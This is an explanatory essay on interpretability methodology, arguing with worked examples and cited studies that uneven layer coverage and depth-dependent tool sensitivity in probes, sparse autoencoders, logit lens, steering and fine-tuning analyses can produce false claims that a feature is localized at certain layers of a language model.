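# How uneven analysis coverage across layers creates false localization claims

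## What a claim about depth says, and what it needs

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a piece of text continues. It processes text through a fixed series of layers, each of which uses the output of the one before. A layer's depth is its position in the series. Researchers who study the insides of these networks often report that a feature or behaviour occurs at a certain depth, for example that a model represents the truth of a statement in its middle layers. A localization claim like this means that the feature or behaviour is concentrated at some layers and weaker or absent at the others.

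Some localization claims are true, but others arise only because researchers examined some layers more fully than the rest, or used a tool that worked better on them, and so found more there. Both cases produce the same kind of depth profile, a curve of results plotted against depth, so readers can't tell from the curve alone which case it is.

### Layers, heads and neurons

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which first split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turn each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains for non-experts that a stack of blocks, called layers, then refines that vector. The vector at a given layer and token is an activation. The running vector that each layer reads from and adds to is the residual stream.

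A layer has two working parts. Its attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. Its multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on one token at a time and consists of neurons, each of which responds to some pattern in the vector and writes something back in proportion. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, write the whole step as a sum, which in simplified notation is:

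x(l+1) = x(l) + attention output(l) + MLP output(l)

Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 5 writes is still part of the sum at layer 20 unless a layer in between cancels it. We should therefore expect most information to be present across a broad stretch of layers, and a claim that something exists only at layer 15 needs an explanation of why it is missing from the others.

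### Three tools

A probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a layer's activations. For example, *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to tell from the activations of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a prompt sought help with a cyberattack. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

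Activation patching tests whether the model uses an activation. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines the method as overwriting an activation in one run of the model with the activation from another run and watching the output. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with Paris and "The Colosseum is in" with Rome. If copying one activation from the first run into the second changes the second answer from Rome to Paris, that activation was enough to change the city.

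A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate model trained to break activations, usually from one layer, into many rarely active features. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used one to find a feature in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge.

A researcher can repeat any of these measurements at a series of layers, which is called a layer sweep, but sweeps cost money. SAEs need separate training for each layer, and Zhang and colleagues note that the expense can limit them to a subset of layers. Patching costs grow in proportion to the number of things patched. Uneven analysis often starts as a reasonable budget decision.

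### Found here, stronger here, absent elsewhere

Suppose a paper reports a feature "at layer 15". That can mean three things:

- Presence: we found it at layer 15.
- Comparison: it is stronger at layer 15 than elsewhere.
- Absence: it is not at the other layers.

A claim that a feature is present at layer 15 needs evidence only from layer 15. The report of a Golden Gate Bridge feature is a presence claim of this kind, about a model's middle layer. Templeton and colleagues trained all three of their SAEs, the largest with about 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose that layer partly because they expected to find interesting, abstract features there. They did find abstract features, and they describe their set as incomplete. The paper makes no mistake here, but a reader would if they took it as evidence that abstract features are concentrated in the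 middle of the network. The researchers' expectation helped determine where they trained the SAEs, and without SAEs at other layers, their results can't show that the middle has more abstract features than the rest of the network.

A comparison claim needs the same measurement at other layers, and a difference larger than the noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) swept probes over ten layers in three models, for three concepts, and scored them by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The layer the paper had used never scored more than 0.006 below the best layer, and the 95% intervals of the two always overlapped. Overlapping intervals do not prove that two layers are equal, but a lead of 0.006 is too small to show that a concept sits at one rather than the other, even before accounting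 for selection inflation, the upward bias of the best among many noisy results.

An absence claim is the hardest to support because it rests on failures to find something. A patch can leave the output unchanged even when the patched activation carries the relevant information. Other activations in the same run may carry a second copy, which keeps the answer at Rome, or the patch may move the output in the right direction but not far enough to change the top word. Lincroft and colleagues therefore go too far when they tell readers that an unchanged output means the information "was encoded elsewhere". *Position* (2026), an audit of unstated assumptions in the field, lists a related assumption for patching studies, that the components under test account for all the causal pathways. A study that has patched ten heads successfully has shown that those ten matter, but much less about the heads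 outside the set.

### Who relies on these claims

The distinction matters in practice because people use localization claims to choose layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, discusses three uses for safety: monitoring a model, steering it, and editing its knowledge. These uses require different claims.

Monitoring requires only that the signal be present at the layer being read. If a probe at layer 15 catches dangerous requests, it does so whatever happens at layer 25. Kramár and colleagues, whose findings informed the misuse probes that Google has deployed on Gemini, read a single fixed layer from the middle of the model. Comparing layers helps in choosing a good one. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) sweeps all 32 layers and selects the earliest layer with the highest score.

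Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations to push its behaviour in some direction, and deciding where to steer requires comparing layers. In *TopoSteer*, Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-8B towards conscientious answers one layer at a time. Steering at layer 15 helped, steering at early layers did almost nothing, and steering at some other layers made the model do worse than with no steering. Averaged over six such persona tasks, the probability of the desired answer was 77.6% without steering, 80.0% with steering at a random layer and 83.4% with steering at the layer their method picked. On Qwen-7B the figures were 85.2%, 85.6% and 85.8%, so depth does not matter this much in every model.

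Some model edits work only if the targeted knowledge is absent from other layers. For example, a developer who alters one layer's weights to delete hazardous knowledge assumes that no other layer holds a usable copy.

Claims about depth can also change substantially when only the analysis changes. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, ran an automated search for the connections that GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 144 attention heads, uses to pick the right name to finish a sentence about two people. Mahale kept the model fixed and varied seven analytic choices, with every option taken from a published implementation. Of the 7,561 combinations that gave a result, 47.9% placed the behaviour mainly in early layers, 43.6% in late layers and 8.5% in the middle. Part of the split came from differences in the size of the circuits, the sets of connections that the search returned.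 Among circuits of equal size, two analyses still disagreed about depth 27% of the time. This is one small model and one task, and more than half of the planned combinations gave no result, so the percentages are not the odds for a typical study.

### Counting hits

How does an analysis produce a depth profile that the network does not have? Take one layer l and count.

The layer has M candidates, the things a researcher could examine: features, neurons, heads, token positions or examples. Of these, N are truly relevant to the behaviour. Coverage, c, is the share of the candidates that the researcher examined. Sensitivity, s, is the probability that the method detects a relevant candidate, given that the researcher examined it. The false-positive rate, f, is the probability that an irrelevant candidate passes as relevant anyway. Then:

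expected hits = c · [N · s + (M − N) · f]

The first term in the brackets counts true finds and the second counts false alarms. Coverage multiplies both, since a candidate that nobody examined can be neither. All the letters except f and M usually differ from layer to layer in practice, and they are all free to. (For measurements that come as a continuous score, "hit" presupposes a threshold, a cutoff below which a result counts as absent.)

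Now suppose the network is perfectly flat, so that every layer has M = 10,000 candidates, N = 100 relevant ones, and f = 0.001, and only the analysis varies across layers.

| Layer | Truly relevant | Coverage c | Sensitivity s | Expected hits | Hits divided by c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 9 | 90 |
| 15 | 100 | 1 | 0.8 | 90 | 90 |
| 25 | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 | 100 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 | undefined |

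In a plot of hits by layer, layer 15 has far more than any other. A paper could report that the behaviour "emerges in the middle layers", and every number in it would be correct. With N, M and f constant across layers, only coverage (c) and sensitivity (s) can make the number of hits vary with depth. If false alarms are rare enough to ignore, each layer's hits come to roughly N · c · s, so the depth profile is roughly proportional to coverage times sensitivity.

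Ecologists face the same problem. In *Ignoring Imperfect Detection in Biological Surveys Is Dangerous*, Guillera-Arroita, Lahoz-Monfort and colleagues (2014) point out that if a survey ignores missed animals, it maps where a species is likely to be detected, which can differ from where it lives. They simulated one species that occupied 40% of sites, with a detection chance per visit of 0.42 to 0.64 depending on the site, and another that occupied 80%, with a chance of 0.14 to 0.27. After two visits, the expected share of sites with a sighting is about 27 to 35% for the first species and 21 to 37% for the second. The raw counts hardly distinguish the two, although the second species is twice as widespread. The counts also show a trend across sites, even though each species' occupancy was the same everywhere.

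### What division can repair

Dividing the hits by c corrects for partial coverage if the examined candidates are a fair sample of the layer. Layer 5 goes from 9 to 90 and matches layer 15. But if the researchers started with the most promising tenth, they have probably already found more than a tenth of what is there, and dividing by 0.1 gives too high an estimate. Division also magnifies noise. A count of 9 that could easily have been 6 or 12 becomes an estimate of 90 that could easily have been 60 or 120.

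Layer 30 has zero coverage, so the formula gives zero hits there whether N is 0, 100 or 10,000. Dividing by c can't recover N, because it means dividing zero by zero. The data therefore set no limit on N beyond the trivial one that it cannot exceed M.

The case is different for a layer where the researchers examined a random tenth of the candidates, at sensitivity 0.8, and found nothing. Each relevant candidate there had an 8% chance of being found. If the layer held 36 of them, the search would have missed them all less than 5% of the time, so the layer probably holds fewer. Finding nothing in such a small sample is weak evidence of absence, while not searching a layer provides no evidence.

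Layer 25 needs another repair, since its coverage is already complete. Solving the formula for N gives:

N = (hits / c − M · f) / (s − f)

For layer 25 that is (29.9 − 10) / (0.2 − 0.001) = 100, the true value. Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, for faulty medical tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant women (5.3%) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. With a sensitivity of 0.941 and a false-positive rate of 0.031, the corrected estimate is 2.4%, so more than half of the positives were probably false. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. If s equals f, the denominator is zero and the results contain no information about N, however many candidates the researcher examines.

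The correction therefore needs values for s and f, and a depth profile needs them at each layer. The two causes of a false profile differ here. When researchers examined some layers less than others, a reader can usually tell from the methods section which layers had an SAE. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), for example, reports that public SAEs for Gemma-2-27B-it existed only at layers 10, 22 and 34. Researchers could fill these gaps with more work of the same kind.

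Using a weaker instrument at some layers leaves no such trace, because the sweep still has a point at every depth and looks complete. Adding candidates or examples only makes the wrong curve smoother. To learn s for a layer, researchers have to test the instrument there on a case with a known answer.

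## Layers that were never examined, or examined less

Researchers usually skip layers to save money. How much they save depends on the tool, so some studies have a better excuse than others.

### What a full sweep costs

Activation patching is expensive because each patch needs its own run of the model, called a forward pass. The number of runs is:

forward passes = layers × token positions × examples × components per layer

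Suppose a researcher patches the residual stream at every layer of a 32-layer model, one token at a time, on 100 prompts of 20 tokens. That takes 32 × 20 × 100 = 64,000 runs, or 16,000 if the researcher patches only every fourth layer. Patching each of the 32 attention heads separately at every layer takes about two million. The count is much larger for neurons. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, counted 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters.

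Researchers can cover every layer without running a real patch on every component. They first estimate the effect of every patch at once from the model's gradients, which takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair of prompts, and then run real patches only on the components that rank highest. The estimate can wrongly rank a component low, so they also patch random subsets of the remaining components and calculate how large a missed effect could still be. A researcher who skips layers could do the same with a random sample of what was skipped.

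Probing every layer takes much less compute. One forward pass computes the activations of all layers, so skipping layers saves only some disk space and the training of a few small classifiers.

SAEs require the most work before a sweep can start. *ScopeSAE* (Zeng, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the training and storage they need grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. Someone then has to find out what the features mean. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes the usual automatic method, in which a stronger language model is given the texts on which a feature is most active and asked for a short description. This takes at least one request per feature, and a single layer can have a million features.

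### The usual savings

Some studies analyze every second or fourth layer. This leaves the smallest gaps, but it can still miss a band of layers that falls between two sampled ones. Others analyze one early, one middle and one late layer, so they can only distinguish between those three positions. Others analyze only the later half of the network, often because previous work suggested that abstract information is there. Their results can't contradict that work, because they can't reveal the same information in early layers that weren't examined.

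The last common way to save work is to analyze only the layers that already have a public SAE. Someone else chose those layers, possibly for a different purpose.

### Which layers have a public SAE

Public SAE coverage has improved a lot. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum et al., 2024) covers all layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only select layers of the 27B model. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), covers every layer of five sizes of Gemma 3. Llama Scope does the same for Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen-Scope for seven Qwen models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang et al., 2026) describes SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of three Qwen3 models, but for the largest, only the SAEs for the first nine layers have been released so far. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published SAEs for one layer in each of two Llama models,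 and its Hugging Face page lists one for DeepSeek-R1.

| SAE release | Model | Layers in the model | Layers with an SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 26, 42 | all |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 42 | 9, 20, 31 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | 46 | 10, 22, 34 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, five sizes | 18 to 62 | all |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | all |
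| Qwen-Scope | seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models | 24 to 64 | all |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B, 4B | 28, 36 | all |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3 8B | 36 | 0 to 8 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 19 |
| Goodfire | Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 50 |
| Goodfire | DeepSeek-R1 | 61 | 37 |

The partial rows would lead to very different localization claims. Anyone who uses the SAEs of He and colleagues on Qwen3 8B will find features only in the first quarter of the network. Goodfire's three layers, one in each of three models, are all about 60% of the way through. Someone who pooled the published features of those three models would find them all at about the same relative depth, and might mistake this for a regularity across models.

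Many models now have SAEs for every layer, so researchers can no longer justify skipping layers in those models by saying that no SAE exists. For example, *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) used existing SAEs at the output of every layer of a GPT-2 model (12 layers), a Gemma model (26 layers) and a Llama model (32 layers).

Gemma Scope covers all layers of Gemma 2 2B, but not equally. According to Google's model card, most layers have residual-stream SAEs in two sizes, with about 16,000 and 66,000 features. Layer 12, near the middle, has seven sizes, the largest with about a million features. In total, layer 12 has 2.08 million features, about 25 times as many as the 82,000 at a typical layer. Many of these are duplicates or finer versions of each other, so layer 12 does not have 25 times as many distinct concepts. Still, a rare concept may get its own feature only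 in a very large SAE, and then people will find it at layer 12 and not at layer 8.

Gemma Scope 2 has a milder version of the same imbalance. It has sparse autoencoders of two sizes for every layer, but four sizes for the layers at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% of the depth. Each of those four layers has about five times as many residual-stream features in total as any other layer. The model card, Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, recommends the four-layer set to everyone who isn't doing a full circuit analysis. That is sensible advice for finding a good feature to steer with, but anyone who follows it will find no features in the first quarter of the model or in the last 15%.

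### A dictionary belongs to its layer

Zeng and colleagues point out that an SAE's features describe only the layer chosen before training, although the layer that matters for a prediction may vary between tokens.

One alternative, ScopeSAE, chooses a layer separately for each token. It uses gradients to estimate how much the next-token prediction depends on each layer's activation, selects the activation with the highest estimate, and trains one SAE on all the selected activations.

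ScopeSAE does not depend on a single layer, but it still depends on which layers the researcher includes. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, it could select features only from layers 3 to 11. They took this range from an earlier study, partly on the grounds that the first layers mostly assemble tokens into words. ScopeSAE therefore could not have found features in layer 14, even if relevant ones exist there.

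### Features without labels

An SAE feature without a label is also easy to miss, because most people look for features by searching the labels. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, has had pages for unlabeled features. For example, the explanations field for one layer-2 feature of Gemma 3 4B read "No Explanations Found". A text search for the feature's meaning can't return a page like that.

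Labelling lags behind training because there are so many features. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, January 2026) announced pages for more than 64 million features of Gemma 3 models. The SAEs were final, but labels for some models were still missing.

One response is to label a few features everywhere. Kruger, in *60 Layers of Interpretability*, trained SAEs on all 60 layers of Gemma 4 31B and published labels for 50 features per layer out of 43,008, or 0.1%. Coverage is tiny but the same at every depth, which makes it better for comparing layers than a complete set of labels for a few of them. (These are 50 selected features, though, and a comparison also needs the selection to work the same way at each layer.)

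The other response is to concentrate on some layers. Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, a news post from November 2025, lists new labels from a better labelling method for layers 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 24, 26, 28, 30 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B. All of these layers are in the second half of their model. Other layers could still have older labels, so part of the difference may be in label quality rather than number.

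### A flat network that seems to have a middle

To see how large an effect uneven labelling can have, consider a model with 32 layers and 10,000 features per layer. Suppose that 50 features in every layer (0.5%) are relevant to some behaviour, so they are spread evenly across the layers. Researchers can label only 80,000 features, but their labels are always right. They label every feature in six middle layers, then label 20,000 features chosen at random from the other 26 layers.

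| | Labels per layer | Expected finds per layer | Expected finds in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 middle layers | 10,000 | 50 | 300 |
| 26 other layers | 769 | 3.8 | 100 |
| Same budget, spread evenly over 32 layers | 2,500 | 12.5 | 400 |

The middle layers make up 19% of the depth but account for 75% of the relevant features found. They appear to have 13 times as many relevant features per layer as the others, entirely because of the labelling.

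Now suppose the plot omits layers with fewer than ten finds to reduce clutter. Each of the 26 other layers has only about a 0.4% chance of reaching ten, so in roughly nine out of ten such studies all 26 would be missing from the plot. The reader would then see six layers with about 50 relevant features each and nothing elsewhere.

I would want researchers planning a study like this to notice the last row of the table, where the even spread finds just as many relevant features, 400, for the same money. The only advantage of concentrating the labels here is a complete list for six layers. That list can be useful, for example for working out how the features of one layer interact, but it is a bad basis for comparing depths.

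Researchers who have already labelled layers unevenly can still recover part of the comparison by dividing each layer's count by its coverage, because the 20,000 labelled features were chosen at random. The estimate for a single thinly labelled layer has a standard error of about 24, but the average over all 26 layers is 50 with a standard error of about 5. That is precise enough to show that the middle is not 13 times as rich as the rest.

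### A grid that starts at 60%

*Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) makes a claim about depth that extends beyond the layers tested. The researchers looked for a signal in a model's activations that separates right answers from wrong ones. Using fifty questions, they computed the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, and scored new answers along that direction. They tried this at depths from 60% to 90% of the network in five models. The best layers were between 56% and 70% of the way through, and the paper claims "universal optimality at 65–70% depth". It interprets this as a transition at that depth, where models shift from encoding syntax and shallow meaning to encoding the quality of an answer.

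Showing a transition requires measurements from before and after it, but the study tested nothing in the first half of any model. On 500 questions, Gemma-2-2B's accuracy was 65.0% at the shallowest depth tested and 67.6% at a depth of 0.70, each with a standard error of about two points, so the results show no sign of a drop towards the earlier, untested layers. For Llama-3.2-1B, the selected layer was the shallowest one on the grid, which usually means the grid should have started earlier.

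The paper reports that finding a direction takes about 250 forward passes and under five minutes on a consumer graphics card. Those passes also compute the activations at all the earlier layers, so expense does not explain the gap in coverage.

The grid is also coarser than it looks. Llama-3.2-1B has 16 layers, so depths 0.75 and 0.80 both map to layer 12, and the two identical points in the plot are the same measurement plotted twice. Accuracy was 40.2% at layer 11, 53.2% at layer 12, and 38.4% at depth 0.90. The paper treats layer 12 as a special depth at which this model organises its representations differently.

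The spike at layer 12 may be a numerical fault rather than a fact about the model. The paper also reports that the lowest-scoring answer was correct on 54.0% of questions at that layer. Added to the share of questions where the highest-scoring answer was correct, this comes to more than 100%. An answer can have both the highest and the lowest score only if all the answers to that question tie, so the method did not rank the answers on at least 7% of the questions. Results for layers 10 and 13 would have helped to show whether the spike was isolated, but the detailed table for this model omits both.

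A smaller problem is that the paper lists Qwen-2.5-7B as having 32 layers when it has 28, so the relative depth reported for that model is unreliable.

The results support a narrower claim, that among layers from 60% to 90% of the depth, those near the shallow end tended to work best. Four of the five models peaked at 65% or 70%, not at the edge of the range, which is some evidence of a local peak there. Whether there is a higher peak at 40% is an open question.

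### Are neighbouring layers alike?

The best defence of a sparse grid of layers is that the choice of layer within a region hardly matters. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so measurements at layers 16 and 17 should be roughly the same.

In *Linguistic Features of Local Geometry in Language Models*, Domenichelli, Macocco and colleagues (2026) examined one early, one middle and one late layer in each of three models. For each short text, they estimated the local dimension of its activation, meaning the number of independent directions in which the activations of its nearest neighbours vary. They then tried to predict this number from linguistic features of the text, such as its length and its share of nouns. The predictions were best at the middle layer in all three models. In Pythia-6.9B, for example, the features explained 26% of the variation at layer 2, 51% at layer 16 and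 26% at layer 31.

They then repeated the analysis on adjacent layers in two of the models, with different numbers of neighbours. The middle layers passed easily. With 2,000 neighbours, layers 16 and 17 of Pythia scored 0.507 and 0.502, and layers 14 and 15 of Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.582 and 0.573. In Qwen, with their main estimator of dimension, both middle layers stayed ahead of all the early and late layers tested at every neighbourhood size. The layers at the two ends were less alike. Here are their Pythia results with the same estimator, arranged as two grids that differ by one layer:

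| Neighbours | Layers used | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1, 16, 31 | 0.200 | 0.457 | 0.230 |
| 500 | 2, 17, 32 | 0.204 | 0.438 | 0.351 |
| 3,000 | 1, 16, 31 | 0.299 | 0.515 | 0.244 |
| 3,000 | 2, 17, 32 | 0.491 | 0.497 | 0.506 |

With 500 neighbours, the middle layers are ahead on both grids. With 3,000, the first grid shows a clear peak in the middle, but shifting every point by one layer to get the second grid leaves practically no difference between depths.

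I don't think this overturns the paper's conclusion. The main analysis used 1,000 neighbours, and the middle layers were ahead at both 500 and 2,000 on either grid. A neighbourhood of 3,000 is a fifth of the 15,000 reference texts, so it is hardly local. Layer 32 is Pythia's last layer, and common software stores the last layer's output after an extra normalization step. That may explain some of its difference from layer 31, but it would not explain the gap between layers 1 and 2.

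So the defence holds for the middle layers of these two models but is weak for the first and last few, where activations seem to change faster from one layer to the next. An evenly spaced grid is therefore least reliable in those layers, which researchers also leave out most often.

Checking the immediate neighbours also leaves the large gaps unfilled. After the extra runs, Domenichelli and colleagues had prediction scores for six of Pythia's 32 layers, with nothing between 2 and 16 or between 17 and 31. Their results support the claim that the middle does better than the ends at moderate neighbourhood sizes, but they don't show whether the peak is at layer 10, 16 or 22. Runs at layers 9 and 24 would have been more useful for locating the peak than one at layer 17.

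## Tools that work better at some depths

A sweep that covers every layer can still produce a false depth profile if its tool is less sensitive at some depths, as it was at layer 25 in the earlier counting example. Real tools can lose sensitivity in several ways.

### Reading a middle layer with the output vocabulary

A transformer produces its output by normalizing the residual stream after the last layer and multiplying it by a matrix U, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The logit lens applies this last step to an earlier layer l:

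logits(l) = U · norm(x(l))

Researchers then read the highest-scoring tokens as a description of the activation. After the last layer, the description is exact because it is the model's real output. After any earlier layer, the lens leaves out what the remaining layers would add. In a model with layers 0 to 15, a reading after layer 14 omits one layer's contribution, and a reading after layer 7 omits eight. Early layers may also represent a concept in a direction that U maps to unrelated tokens, so the lens can return nonsense even when the concept is present.

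Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained small language models to have harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in any military context, and tested whether interpretability tools could find them. They applied the logit lens to the difference in activations between each quirky model and the model it came from, at layers 7, 14 and 15 of the 16-layer OLMo2-1B. They scored each layer by adding up the probabilities of the quirk-related tokens among the lens's top 100. In five models with the submarine quirk, the score was at most 0.05% at layer 7, 0.3% to 10% at layer 14, and 3% to 69% at layer 15.

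Much of the rise in the lens's curve reflects the lens itself, so the curve is weak evidence that the quirk arises late in the network. The same researchers also used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles worked well at both layer 7 and layer 14, and neither layer was consistently better, so layer 7 already carried information about the quirks.

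The lens isn't always weakest at early layers, though. For a different quirk, a preference for Italian food, six of seven models had their highest lens score at layer 7. In one of them, the scores at the three layers were 2.4%, 0.3% and 0.01%. Szablewski and colleagues count the layer-7 scores as noise because they are no higher than the scores from checking models for quirks they didn't have. A newer variant, the Jacobian lens, corrects for how representations change between layers and should work better at early layers.

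The best depth for steering also varied by quirk. Steering revealed the Italian-food quirk best at layer 7 and the submarine quirk best at the later layers, although both quirks were in versions of the same 16-layer model. Either the quirks sit at different depths or steering works differently on them, and we can't tell which from a sweep with one tool.

### SAEs that score well and find little

SAEs can differ in quality between layers even when researchers train them all by the same recipe. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *D-Scope*, trained 150 SAEs on two image-generating transformers, at layers 2, 8, 14, 20 and 26. To find a feature for "red dress", their method compares the phrase with the image patches that activate each feature most. This works only for features that enough images activate. They therefore sampled 184 features from each SAE and counted those that were active in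 at least 64 of 1,000 images, a share they call evidence coverage. (Despite the name, it limits sensitivity: the method can't identify the other features even if a researcher examines them all.)

Here are their results for one recipe on the model Nitro-1-PixArt:

| Layer | Variance explained by the SAE | Features in use during training | Evidence coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.97% | 7.4% | 0.5% |
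| 8 | 98.64% | 95.7% | 75.5% |
| 14 | 97.31% | 95.5% | 52.2% |
| 20 | 96.16% | 99.9% | 97.8% |
| 26 | 94.50% | 100% | 99.5% |

The 0.5% at layer 2 is one feature out of 184. Anyone who used these SAEs to map visual concepts by depth would find almost none at layer 2 and many at layer 26. Part of that difference comes from the recipe, since another recipe reached 12.5% at layer 2. None of the 15 recipes did better there, so the layer may also have fewer features that many images activate.

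Explained variance, shown in the second column, is a standard measure of SAE quality, but it is highest at layer 2, where the SAE is least useful. A researcher who used it to check whether the tool worked equally well at every layer would rank the layers backwards.

A few huge activations can produce this combination of a good score and a poor SAE. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, studied language models in which a handful of very large values account for most of the variation in the activations. Nearly all of that variation lies along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE that reproduces this direction explains most of the variance, however badly it reproduces the rest. If w is the direction's share of the variance, and the SAE reproduces it almost perfectly, then:

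unexplained share of the rest ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

In Qwen-2.5-7B, their SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained.

This distortion can change with depth. In Pythia-1.4B, w was 93–94% at layers 3 and 12 but only 11% at layer 23, the last of 24. If an SAE at each of these layers leaves 1% of the total variance unexplained, the unexplained share of the variance outside the main direction is about 15% at layers 3 and 12 and about 1% at layer 23.

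The features that appear most important are also less reliable at the affected layers. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs several times from different random starting points and checked whether the 50 features with the largest effect on the model's predictions reappeared. Only 14% did at layer 3 and 8% at layer 12, compared with 96% at layer 23. When the researchers removed the dominant direction before training, the figures for layers 3 and 12 rose to 68% and 92%. Nearly all of the gap between layers 12 and 23 therefore came from how they had trained the SAE. The original figures could be misread as evidence that the model has well-defined features only at the end.

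### The same push is larger in early layers

Sweeps that change a model have a similar problem, because a change of fixed size has a different relative size at each depth. Write u(l) for everything that layer l adds to the residual stream, so that x(l+1) = x(l) + u(l). The squared length, or norm, of the stream then follows:

‖x(l+1)‖² = ‖x(l)‖² + 2 x(l)·u(l) + ‖u(l)‖²

The last term is never negative. The middle term is close to zero if the layer's update is roughly perpendicular to the existing content, as two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions nearly always are. The norm therefore grows unless layers systematically write against the existing content. It would grow with the square root of depth if updates had constant size, and exponentially if their size were proportional to the current norm.

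Heimersheim and Turner (2023), in *Residual stream norms grow exponentially over the forward pass*, measured growth of about 4.5% per layer in GPT-2 XL. That model has 48 layers, and 1.045 to the power of 48 is 8.3, so the stream ends up about eight times as long as it began. Now take a stream that starts with a norm of 100, and steer it with a vector of norm 50:

| Layers passed | Norm of the stream | Steering vector as a share of it |
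|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 50% |
| 12 | 170 | 29% |
| 24 | 288 | 17% |
| 36 | 488 | 10% |
| 48 | 827 | 6% |

A sweep at this fixed strength tests a different dose at every layer. Too weak a push does nothing, and too strong a push makes the model produce nonsense, so the best layer may simply be the one where 50 happens to be the right amount. If the right amount is 17% at every depth, the sweep will peak at layer 24. Doubling the strength would move the peak about 16 layers later, with no change in the model. (A fixed cutoff on the size of activations has the opposite bias, because more of them pass it as they grow.)

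The remedy is to set the steering strength relative to the layer. Xu and colleagues multiply their steering vector by the typical norm of the activations at the layer they steer. Szablewski and colleagues look for the largest strength that still leaves the model's text coherent. The first method equalizes the vector's size relative to the activations, while the second roughly equalizes how much steering degrades the text, and they may give different best layers. A localization claim from steering is much more convincing if the same layer works best at several strengths.

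### Equal doses in fine-tuning

Some layers can also be changed more than others without anyone choosing this. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data or a new task, and researchers have often found that it changes later layers the most, which is one reason people freeze the early layers to save money. But later layers may change more only because they are closer to the output, where the error is measured, and so receive larger updates.

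Billa (2026) tested this directly in *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* by comparing activations before and after fine-tuning at seven depths and fitting a line to the amount of change. A positive slope means more change in layers nearer the output. In the control condition, Billa rescaled the update after every training step so that each layer's weights changed by the same 0.1% of their norm.

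Without the control, the slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs. That count overstates the evidence somewhat, because it includes runs in which Billa froze the bottom half of the network or used lower learning rates for earlier layers, and both methods push the change towards the output by design. But the runs with one learning rate for all layers had positive slopes too.

With the control, the results split. A selection:

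| Model | Type of layer | Training task | Usual slope | Slope with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | sequential | fill in hidden words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| GPT-2 medium | sequential | predict the next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | predict the next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125m | sequential | contrastive (SimCSE) | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| CodeGen-350M | parallel | predict the next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
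| Pythia-160m | parallel | predict the next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160m | parallel | contrastive (SimCSE) | 0.418 | −0.106 |

In a sequential layer, the MLP reads the output of the attention heads, while in a parallel layer both read the same input. A contrastive task trains the model to give similar activations to matching texts and different activations to texts that don't match. The positive slope remained in 10 of 12 cases with sequential layers but in only 2 of 8 with parallel layers, if we treat one slope of 0.018 as zero.

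The larger models don't support the conclusion that only sequential models really change most near the output. For next-token prediction with equal steps, the slope was 0.099 in the sequential OPT-1.3B and 0.265 in the parallel Pythia-1.4B. Billa describes the difference between the two types as narrowing with scale, but in this pair the order reversed.

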